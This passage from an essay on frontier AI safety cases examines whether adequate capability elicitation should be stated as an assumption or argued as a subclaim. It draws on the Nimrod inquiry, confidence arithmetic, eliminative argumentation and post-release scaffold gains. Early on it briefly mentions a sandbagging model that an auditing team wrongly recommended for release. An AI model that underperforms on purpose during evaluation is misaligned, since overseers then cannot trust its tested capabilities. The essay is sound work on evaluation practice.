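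A board member can read the assumption draft in under a minute and see that its conclusion depends on the elicitation. Stating that the model lacks the capability, provided that it was tested properly, is honest if nobody knows how good the test was. The draft also can't mislead anyone with weak evidence, as the blue team did in AISI's auditing game when it recommended a sandbagging model for release.

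People tend to drop the condition when they repeat the conclusion. For example, the claim "the model cannot raise a novice to the level of a trained attacker" appears in a press release without the assumption it depends on. The developer can prevent this by putting the condition in the claim itself.

Even then, someone has to decide whether the condition holds. The developer knows which scaffolds the team tried and why it stopped, and the board and the regulator mostly don't. Treating adequacy as an assumption therefore leaves the question to people who know less than the developer, and relies on them being good at questioning assumptions. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, repeats a warning from the safety researcher Tim Kelly that this skill is too often missing.

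*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* suggests a compromise. Engineers often rely on simplifications that are strictly false, and the paper proposes that they state each one and show that it is "true enough" for the decision. "Our evaluators drew out everything the model can do" is false of almost any test, since some untried prompt would probably have done a little better. But the decision in the 40-task example changes only if the evaluators missed at least 10 tasks. The developer could write: "We treat 6 as the model's true score. It is probably too low, but an error of up to 9 tasks would not change our conclusion."

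That is almost as short as the assumption draft and much more informative. The developer must still explain why the error is unlikely to be larger than 9 tasks, and the explanation would need some of the evidence in the subclaim draft.

### "Safe anyway"

The best-known example of an assumption ruining a safety case is the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance plane. On 2 September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official inquiry, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. Its executive summary, which a training company has reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, traces the fire to fuel that escaped, most likely during mid-air refuelling, and met a hot duct.

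The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team drew up the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and that this assumption fatally undermined the work. People came to treat the safety case as paperwork. He concluded that preparing it with proper care would have prevented the loss.

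Thirty years of flying is some evidence of safety, but the aircraft changed in that time. British Aerospace added another hot duct in about 1979 and a permanent air-to-air refuelling system in about 1989, and both contributed to the danger. Fuel also leaked in the 1970s and 1980s, and Haddon-Cave's speech describes how people got used to the leaks.

An evaluation team can think about a model in the same way. If last year's model solved 3 of the 40 tasks and never helped anyone carry out an attack, the team may take a new model's score of 6 as confirmation that these models are harmless, and treat elicitation as a formality. But last year's model may have been harmless with last year's scaffolds, which is weaker evidence about a new model with better tools.

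Nimrod is usually told as a story about assumptions, and it most clearly shows the danger of leaving one unstated. The people involved believed that the aircraft was "safe anyway". If they had written "we assume that the aircraft is safe because it has flown for 30 years" on the first page, somebody might have asked about the leaks. Nimrod doesn't show that a subclaim would have been enough.

The document also listed the fatal danger, as Hazard H73. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and H73 was both. According to the summary, the company deliberately did not disclose the scale of this at the handover meetings. The Ministry's team later rated H73 "Tolerable", and QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports. A subclaim likewise exposes a weakness only to people who read it, so the developer in the 40-task example could write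 down the defeater, leave it open, and still get approval.

### What the confidence estimate leaves out

A developer can also hide a weak premise in a number. Suppose the developer in the 40-task example wants to state how confident they are in the whole argument, and gives these probabilities to its parts:

- The tasks represent real attacks well enough: 0.95.
- The evaluators scored the runs correctly: 0.98.
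- The evaluators elicited the model adequately: 0.80.

This example uses invented numbers and assumes, for now, that the three parts are independent. A developer who assumes adequate elicitation multiplies only the first two numbers and gets 0.95 × 0.98 ≈ 0.93. Including elicitation gives 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.80 ≈ 0.74. The remaining doubt rises from 7% to 26%, although the test and the model are the same.

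The 0.93 is the correct confidence if the elicitation was adequate. But a board that reads "confidence: 93%" will probably take it as the overall confidence, even though it doesn't account for doubt about whether the elicitation was adequate, which is the least certain of the three premises.

The result also doesn't depend much on whether the three premises are independent. Barrett and colleagues describe two ways of combining such numbers in Assurance 2.0. The product method multiplies them, as above, and the sum of doubts method subtracts the total doubt from 1, which here gives 1 − (0.05 + 0.02 + 0.20) = 0.73. The sum of doubts doesn't need independence, although Barrett and colleagues list it as an assumption of both methods. The chance that at least one premise is false can never exceed the sum of the separate chances, and the overall confidence can't be higher than the confidence in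 the weakest premise. So if the developer's three numbers are right, the overall confidence is between 0.73 and 0.80 however the premises are related. If the developer leaves elicitation out, the range is 0.93 to 0.95.

A confidence of 0.74 is the chance that all three premises hold. The other 26% is the chance that at least one fails, in which case the developer's argument no longer shows that the model is harmless. The model may still be harmless in that case, so 26% is not the chance that it is dangerous. If three in four models with inadequate elicitation turn out to be harmless anyway, the probability that this model is harmless rises to at least 0.88.

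Counting elicitation also changes where a sensible developer would spend money. Removing all doubt about the scoring would raise the total only from 0.74 to 0.76, while improving elicitation from 0.80 to 0.90 would raise it to 0.84. In the assumption draft, better elicitation would leave the estimate at 0.93, so it would seem to gain the developer nothing. If the board insists on 95%, work on the tasks and the scoring won't be enough, because the total can't exceed the 0.80 for elicitation.

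### Can anyone trust such numbers?

Real safety cases have many more than three parts. Barrett and colleagues tried both methods on a small piece of their cyber safety case, which argues that the developer would detect a new kind of attack and take the AI system offline within seven days. The piece has seven components: three claims that rest on evidence, a side-claim for each, and a side-claim for combining them. The developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each component to have 95% confidence in the whole (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). With the lower values that Barrett and colleagues chose for illustration, the product method gave 0.2 and the sum of doubts gave a negative number, which they rounded up to zero.

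They consider 99.3% extremely difficult to reach for any of these claims, and the seven components are only part of a much larger argument. They mention one remedy, which is to support a claim with several different lines of evidence so that it still holds if one of them fails.

The methods also lower the total when a developer is more thorough. Suppose the 40-task developer realises that the test server might have run a weaker version of the model, checks, and adds the claim "we tested the full-strength model" with a probability of 0.97. The total drops from 0.74 to 0.72, although the safety case is better because it now addresses a doubt that the earlier estimate ignored. Bloomfield and Rushby let authors adjust the result upwards to reward careful argument, but Barrett and colleagues point out that such adjustments are subjective.

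Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work with safety cases, of whom 13 had a negative view of numerical confidence and only one had a positive view. Some doubted that anyone can reliably reduce a complicated body of evidence to a single number. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves attach little significance to the absolute values and recommend using the numbers for comparisons, for example between two versions of an argument.

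The 0.93 estimate leaves out elicitation adequacy, so it is too high if adequacy has any value below 1. The 0.74 estimate includes it at 0.80, a figure that should not be taken as exact. A developer who distrusts the numbers can leave them out of the safety case, but one who prints "93%" should print "if the elicitation was adequate" beside it.

### The case for a subclaim

A reviewer can attack the subclaim draft in detail, and the developer can then repair whatever gives way. They can also work out which new evidence would help most. Barrett and colleagues give a formula for this from Assurance 2.0. When new evidence E₂ joins existing evidence E₁, the probability of a claim C increases by the factor

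P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁).

The factor is large if the new result was likely given that the claim is true, but would otherwise have been somewhat surprising. Suppose the developer's own records justify the 0.80 for elicitation, and an outside team then repeats the test and also stays below 16 tasks. If the elicitation was adequate, this happens 95% of the time. If it wasn't, the probability depends on the team's methods:

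| Outside team's method | Chance of a low score despite poor elicitation | Elicitation adequacy afterwards | Total confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's scaffold | 90% | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Its own scaffold | 40% | 0.90 | 0.84 |

The percentages are again invented. Repeating the test with the developer's scaffold is hardly worth the effort. The assumption draft provides no reason to run either test and no place in the argument for the result.

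### Hours that look like a ceiling

Supporters of the assumption draft can reply that a subclaim invites padding. "Six people spent 400 hours on elicitation" looks like evidence that 6 tasks is the most the model can do, but it only shows how much effort went into elicitation. Reviewers may not notice the difference. One fault Haddon-Cave found in military safety cases generally was that audits looked at process instead of substance. He also quotes a former railway inspector, who complained that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

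The subclaim draft prevents some of this because its subclaim is about the model instead of the evaluators' effort, and a reviewer can see that hours alone don't establish it.

It also helps to ask how much the evidence changed a reviewer's confidence. One measure of the weight of evidence in Assurance 2.0 is the probability of the claim after seeing the evidence minus the probability before. Suppose one reviewer already thought there was a 78% chance that the elicitation was adequate, because earlier models had been weak, and moves to 80% after reading about the 400 hours. Another starts at 50% and moves to 80% after seeing that training raised the score only to 9. Both report 80%, but the evidence added 2 percentage points for the first reviewer and 30 for the second. The first is relying almost entirely on the belief that the model is weak.

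### Looking for confirmation

A more serious objection is that the people who write the subclaim want it to be true. Barrett and colleagues call writing a safety case an example of motivated reasoning, in which people argue towards a conclusion they have already chosen. Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, could lead a developer to choose tasks less likely to bring out the dangerous ability. It could also affect how the team in the 40-task example reads its results, because a score of 20 would prompt a search for mistakes while a score of 6 might not.

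An assumption doesn't avoid this bias. Someone who believes the model is weak will find it even easier to write "we assume adequate elicitation", because they don't have to look at any evidence first. But the objection carries some weight, because a biased subclaim can look more convincing than a biased assumption.

Hawkins tries to catch the bias early. In his method, the author writes one level of the argument, then looks for reasons it might be wrong before writing the next. The author investigates the top claim and may find it false. The 40-task developer would have to ask "what if a novice can fine-tune the model?" before deciding which evidence to collect. If the question came up only after the safety case was finished, the team might have no time or budget left for fine-tuning.

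Barrett and colleagues rely more on people who argue against the safety case. They compare the developer to a defence lawyer, who should make the strongest case for the client and whose bias does little harm because a prosecutor argues the other side. They recommend that the team first attack its own argument, for instance by imagining that the safety case has failed and asking what the most likely reason was. Colleagues who did not help write it should attack it next, and then outsiders. Barrett and colleagues cite an outside review of a missile defence system that found the system might launch by accident. One reviewer attributed this finding partly to the review team's different mindset, since the team had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

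The comparison with a court is slightly too reassuring, because biases cancel out only if both sides are about equally strong, and here the developer holds most of the evidence. The developer has months, the model's weights and the best scaffold, while an outside challenger may have ten days and a list of questions. A reviewer should therefore give little weight to "outside experts found no further defeaters" without knowing what those experts could see and do.

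### Too much to read

The subclaim draft is several times as long as the assumption draft, and a real one would come with transcripts, curves and training records. A tired reviewer may approve an argument because it is long. Haddon-Cave complains of safety cases that are padded to give them a "thud factor" and that treat trivial and catastrophic hazards alike. He also warns of "a false comfort in complexity" and has seen GSN diagrams that were yards long.

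The problem is likely to get worse, because AI systems can now write much of the text. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* warns that a safety case was once evidence that its authors understood the system, but may not be if AI generates it under time pressure. A long appendix on elicitation, for example, may no longer show that someone spent weeks thinking about the subject.

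Instead of leaving out the evidence, a developer can move the details out of the main argument. Haddon-Cave quotes Lord Cullen, who led an inquiry into a British rail crash and thought a safety case need only name the methods and say where to find the details. Hawkins' separate confidence argument serves a similar purpose. The 40-task developer could put the subclaim, its three main results and the open doubts on one page, and keep the transcripts in an appendix.

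However, the page has to contain the results. Kelly warns of diagrams that state "All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and refer the reader to a log that gives a less clear-cut account. "We elicited the model adequately (see appendix)" would do the same, whereas "Training raised the score from 6 to 9 (see appendix)" gives readers a result to assess even if they never open the appendix.

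People may still approve what they haven't read, as happened with the Nimrod. The same paper on understanding proposes that the decision-maker write a short statement of what they do and don't understand, and show that they can explain the argument, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. For example, whoever approves releasing the 40-task model might have to say, without looking, what would happen to the conclusion if a better scaffold added 8 tasks. The paper reports no trials of such tests with real decision-makers, and a busy executive could memorize the answers.

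### Starting from the doubts

In eliminative argumentation, the writer starts by listing the reasons a claim might be false, then tries to remove them. Confidence grows as the doubts disappear. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein proposed this principle in *Eliminative Induction* as a way to judge how much confidence an assurance case deserves. Goodenough (2015) defines confidence as "absence of doubt" in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*.

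*Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues, 2023) explains the method with the claim that it will snow in Vancouver tomorrow. One doubt is that the air may be too dry. A storm over the Pacific counters this doubt, unless the wind changes direction. A forecast counters the doubt about the wind, unless the forecast is wrong. At some point the person writing the argument stops and marks any remaining doubts as residual.

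For the 40-task subclaim, the list of doubts might begin like this:

| Target of the doubt | Doubt | Answer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim | A novice might get the model to 16 tasks by fine-tuning it | Training on 300 solved tasks brought it to 9 | Resolved |
| The evidence | The test server may have run a weaker version of the model | A comparison with the public service, which nobody has made yet | Evidence unavailable |
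| The inference | There may be a way to elicit the model that is not on this list | Two outsiders spent a week looking for missing doubts and added three | Residual |

An ordinary safety case can leave out an entry like the one about the server without anyone noticing. Here, this one stays in the argument as a gap until somebody makes the comparison.

Diemert and colleagues admit that listing doubts only changes the question from "do the subclaims support the claim?" to "have we found all the doubts?" The safety case's author can answer that experienced people searched systematically, but has to accept that some doubt about the list's completeness will remain. For elicitation this doubt is large, because nobody can list every prompt and scaffold.

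BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* reports that the company, which makes software for safety-critical systems, asks its engineers to argue that the system is unsafe. This method makes some use of confirmation bias, since engineers who are looking for problems will tend to find them. The paper is the company's account of its own practice, and it doesn't compare the results with those of engineers who argued that the system was safe.

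An author who wants a particular answer can still cheat by listing doubts that are easy to remove. Resolving "the scoring software may have crashed" and nine similar doubts would make the list look impressive while the doubt about fine-tuning stays open. Diemert and colleagues say that confidence increases every time someone resolves a doubt. Barrett and colleagues are more careful, and leave open whether this adds confidence or only restores what the author had before anyone raised the doubt. Resolving a trivial doubt surely adds almost no confidence.

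Instead of probabilities, Diemert and colleagues use four levels of confidence: unknown, low, moderate and high. The safety case author writes a rule stating which combination of evidence justifies each level, and gives reasons for it. In their example, code inspection and tests together justify moderate confidence that a small sorting program has no defects. A mathematical proof would raise the level, but they don't have one. The 40-task developer could write a similar rule, in which the scaffold search and the token curve justify low confidence, and fine-tuning and an outside team raise it to moderate. Elicitation has no equivalent of a mathematical proof, so a cautious author might not define a route to high confidence.

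Such levels avoid the false precision of 0.74, but they depend just as much on judgement. A reviewer can at least dispute the rule, for example by arguing that an outside team using the developer's own scaffold shouldn't count.

Eliminative argumentation can also be used within other methods. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (2024), which calls it a "contrary approach to assurance", explains how to represent it with the defeaters of Assurance 2.0. Because the doubts stay on record, a reviewer of next year's model in the 40-task example could see that nobody compared the test server with the public service, and ask for the comparison this time.

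## What happens when elicitation improves after the review?

A model may also be able to do more a year after its review, even if nobody has changed it. Users keep looking for better prompts and scaffolds after a release, and falling prices let them run the model for longer. The evaluators in the 40-task example searched the leaderboards up to the day of the test, but four months later someone may post a scaffold that lets the same model complete 17 of the tasks.

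The subclaim "no prompt, scaffold or training within a novice's reach gets the model to 16 tasks" would then be false, and anyone could see that the conclusion had lost its support. The assumption "our evaluators elicited the model's capabilities adequately" describes past work and may still be accurate, so a reader could check it, find nothing wrong, and miss that the model can now help a novice.

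### How large are the gains?

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to measure how much a finished model can still gain. They ran no experiments of their own, but reviewed published results on tools, prompts, scaffolds, fine-tuning data and ways of choosing among several answers. Five points on one test may mean more than five points on another, so they converted each improvement into a "compute-equivalent gain":

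1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with an amount of computing power C.
2. Measure its performance p* with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the computing power C′ that would have reached p* by training alone.
4. The gain is C′/C.

For example, researchers fine-tuned a small model, Toolformer, to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing power to train. The gain on those tests was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold, and the fine-tuning used only about 0.1% as much compute as the original training.

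Most of the gains were above 5 and some were above 20, similar to the range of five to twenty that the AI Security Institute cites. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Some techniques made the model no more expensive to run, while others made it 100 times more expensive. Davidson and colleagues did not count human labour, and they trust the overall picture more than any single estimate. The figures are also old, and reasoning models now think step by step without being asked, so users can't gain much by asking them to.

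More recent papers take a released model and improve only the scaffold, which they call a harness. *Self-Harness* tested this on three models and three benchmarks with the same tools and budget, and all nine scores rose. *SIA* also trained the model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The table adds results from *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026), *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) and *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement for Frontier Reasoning Data Synthesis* (2026).

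| Source | Starting model and test | What changed | Before | After | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement for Frontier Reasoning Data Synthesis* | Qwen3.8-27B, hard mathematics | Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples | 56.3% | 62.5% | 1.1 |
| *Sage-Evolve-Preview* | Claude Opus 4.8, training other models | Scaffold | 35.7 | 42.3 | 1.2 |
| *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* | A small model, planning tasks | Scaffold | 0.164 | 0.297 | 1.8 |
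| *Self-Harness* (2026) | GLM-5, using simulated apps | Scaffold | 44.4% | 85.0% | 1.9 |
| *SIA* (2026) | gpt-oss-120b, legal questions | Scaffold | 13.5% | 50.0% | 3.7 |
| *SIA* | gpt-oss-120b, legal questions | Scaffold and training | 13.5% | 70.1% | 5.2 |

A score of 6 must rise by a factor of about 2.7 to reach the threshold of 16, so only the gains in the last two rows would overturn the conclusion. But these factors don't carry over easily from one test to another, because the possible gain depends on the starting score. A model that starts at 56%, for example, can't double its score. The model tested on 40 tasks starts at 15%, close to the starting score in *SIA*. However, the starting score in *SIA* came from a first scaffold written by an AI agent, and a good evaluation team might have started higher. None of the tests measures a dangerous ability. Typical gains are also probably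 smaller than those in the table, because researchers seldom publish scaffolds that didn't help.

Careful evaluators could also have found some of these gains before the review. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, the small model delivered a plan in 59% of tasks with the first scaffold and 88% with the improved one. On the tasks where it delivered a plan both times, the quality hardly changed. The new scaffold mostly helped in runs where the model would otherwise have delivered no plan, and evaluators can see that kind of failure in transcripts.

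### The margin needs evidence too

A developer can accept that elicitation will improve and leave a safety margin for it. If later users double the score of 6, the model solves 12 tasks and stays below the threshold. If they triple it, the model solves 18 and the conclusion fails. The margin only partly replaces evidence, because the developer now relies on a new subclaim that better elicitation will not multiply the score by more than 2.6 before the next review.

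The most direct way to justify that factor is to run older models with today's best public scaffold and compare the results with their scores at the time of review. Suppose four older models have gained factors of 1.3, 1.5, 1.9 and 2.4. All four are below 2.6, but if the new model is no different in kind from the others, there is a one-in-five chance that it will gain more than any of them. The new model may also differ in kind. Davidson and colleagues point out that many enhancements work only once a model is large enough, so the older models might have gained little because they were too weak to use a good scaffold.

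The developer could instead start from the compute-equivalent gains. Suppose each tenfold increase in training compute has added 4 solved tasks in this family of models. An enhancement worth 5 times the compute would then add about 3 tasks, and one worth 20 times would add about 5, for a total of 11. Two enhancements worth 20 times each would add about 10 if their effects multiply, which would take the model just past 16. Davidson and colleagues call it an important open question whether the effects multiply.

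*Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements* later tried to forecast such gains but concluded that the data were insufficient. It lists problems with the compute-equivalent measure and recommends experiments that study how enhancements combine and that use tests of dangerous capabilities instead of an ill-defined "average task". The AI Security Institute is more hopeful that elicitation experiments can cheaply forecast what models will do later. For instance, the 40-task developer could run the model once with a setup that is far too expensive for a novice now but may be affordable next year.

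Whatever the factor, the same margin also has to cover anything the evaluators missed during the test. If a better scaffold already existed and would have brought the model to 9 tasks, later users would need only a 1.8-fold improvement on that to reach 16.

### From a sixfold buffer to regular reports

Davidson and colleagues recommended a "safety buffer", with protective measures starting before a model reaches the level considered hazardous. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* likewise calls for margins in developers' thresholds, and notes that an unchanged model may need new safeguards when scaffolding improves.

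Anthropic's experience shows how hard it is to keep such a promise. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, included a sixfold buffer, measured in scaling, between its models and the dangerous level. A year later, Anthropic admitted that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish this buffer, that its techniques could not confidently predict one, and that it had relied on observation and rough estimates. Some evaluations had also lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer, though Anthropic thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. It dropped the number in October 2024, explaining that the science of evaluations was too immature to set a precise buffer.

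Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still required a margin but did not quantify it. Anthropic had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". The margin was meant to cover the possibility that someone would improve the model through Anthropic's fine-tuning service, or steal it, in the months after testing. Anthropic noted in a footnote that these effects were very difficult to estimate. If it could not show that the model was far enough below the threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it.

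That version also set two triggers for checking whether a model needed a full new assessment. One was a performance gain in risky domains equivalent to quadrupling the training compute. The other was six months' worth of progress in fine-tuning and elicitation, which Anthropic measured by the calendar because it had no better metric. Anthropic lengthened the interval from three months because teams were rushing their elicitation to meet the deadline.

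Anthropic has relied on regular Risk Reports since version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires a report every three to six months, covering all of Anthropic's publicly deployed models. It sets no numerical buffer and does not state how recent the elicitation behind a report must be. Anthropic also promises extra analyses between reports, triggered by a significantly more capable public model or a significantly riskier internal one. The policy does not list a better scaffold for an already deployed model as a trigger. A report may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, so its information could be seven months old just before the next report appears.

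The new arrangement resembles a safety case that the developer keeps reissuing. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argues from numbered claims, the first of which is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It lists as a limitation that these capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* raises the concern that other companies will use the new policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but on balance it favors honesty about constraints over promises that companies won't keep. That seems right for the buffer, because a sixfold margin that nobody can measure falsely reassures reviewers. Developers still need to leave room for later gains, even without the number.

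The choice of how often to test also depends on a forecast of how quickly elicitation will improve. If better elicitation doubles a fixed model's score every year, the 40-task model needs about 17 months to go from 6 to the threshold of 16, and testing every six months would detect the rise before then. If the score doubles every four months, the model crosses the threshold after about five months and three weeks, shortly before the first six-month test.

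### Events that reopen the case

A developer doesn't have to wait for a fixed date. The safety case can name events that reopen it, much like the foreseeable conditions that signatories of the EU Code must list. For the 40-task model, they might be:

| Event | Why it matters | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| A public scaffold solves at least 3 more of the 20 development tasks than the developer's own | A novice can now download better elicitation than the evaluators had | Reruns the 40 tasks with it within a week |
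| The price of running the model falls to a quarter | $1,000 buys four times as many tokens or attempts | Reruns the test with a budget to match |
| The developer opens a fine-tuning service | Users can train the model without having its weights | Repeats the test with the training that the service allows |
| Someone steals the weights | Attackers can train the model without any restrictions | Reassesses the risk from everyone who may now have them |
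| Six months pass | Attackers may have improvements that they keep secret | Repeats the search for better elicitation |

How precisely each condition is defined matters more than which conditions are listed. "We will revisit this case if elicitation improves significantly" lets the developer decide what is significant, when reopening the case may cost it money. If the condition is instead a count of development tasks, an outsider with access to those tasks can show that it has been met. The price condition matters most for a model whose score was still rising when the evaluators stopped.

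The developer also has to decide whether to keep the model available during the test. Keeping it available would give a novice a week to use the new scaffold, but withdrawing it would mean that a harmless improvement to a programming tool could shut down a product that thousands of companies use. A sensible compromise might be to restrict hacking requests until the result is in, but for that week the safety case would rely on a safeguard rather than on inability alone.

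The template by Goemans and colleagues includes most of the procedures needed for this, but in a different branch. To deal with novel cyberattacks, the developer monitors how people use the system (E2.1), follows a written protocol for revising the safety case when circumstances change (E2.2), and has an emergency protocol for taking the system offline (E2.3). In the elicitation branch, the developer also monitors leaderboards and research, but the template doesn't connect this monitoring to the revision protocol. A developer should connect them, so that a better scaffold found in March leads to a revision of a safety case approved in January.

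Goemans and colleagues name two ways this process can fail. Harm may come faster than anyone can notice and respond, and developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. Those incentives may also discourage developers from looking for better scaffolds for an old model, since finding one could force them to reopen its safety case. Buhl and colleagues' list of research questions includes when and how developers should update safety cases after deployment. A rule that lets outsiders trigger an update would be a useful part of the answer.

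### Models that nobody can recall

This all assumes the developer can still act. If a hosted model turns out to be dangerous with a new scaffold, the developer can block certain requests, close the fine-tuning service or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, people have copies. Reopening the case can then lead to a warning or a stricter decision about the next model, but it can't undo the release. Goemans and colleagues therefore expect the safety case for an open model to need more foresight.

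Later users of an open model can also train its weights, not just change its scaffold. In *SIA*, one task was to make a piece of code run faster. Changing only the scaffold raised the model's reward from 0.105 to 0.120, while changing the scaffold and training the weights raised it to 1.475. Someone who had tried only scaffolds would have concluded that the model was bad at the task. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that one small open model did over 20 percentage points better when researchers trained it with the scaffold in place than when they added the scaffold afterwards, so testing training and scaffolds separately could miss that gain.

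A margin for a hosted model has to last until the next review, but a margin for an open model has to last as long as anyone might want to use the model for harm. Attackers will eventually prefer a newer model, but if the newer models have effective safeguards, the old one may stay attractive for years. The developer of an open model tested on 40 tasks would have to argue that several years of new scaffolds, cheaper computing and private training data won't raise its score from 6 to 16. A factor drawn from six months of experience with older models can't support that argument.
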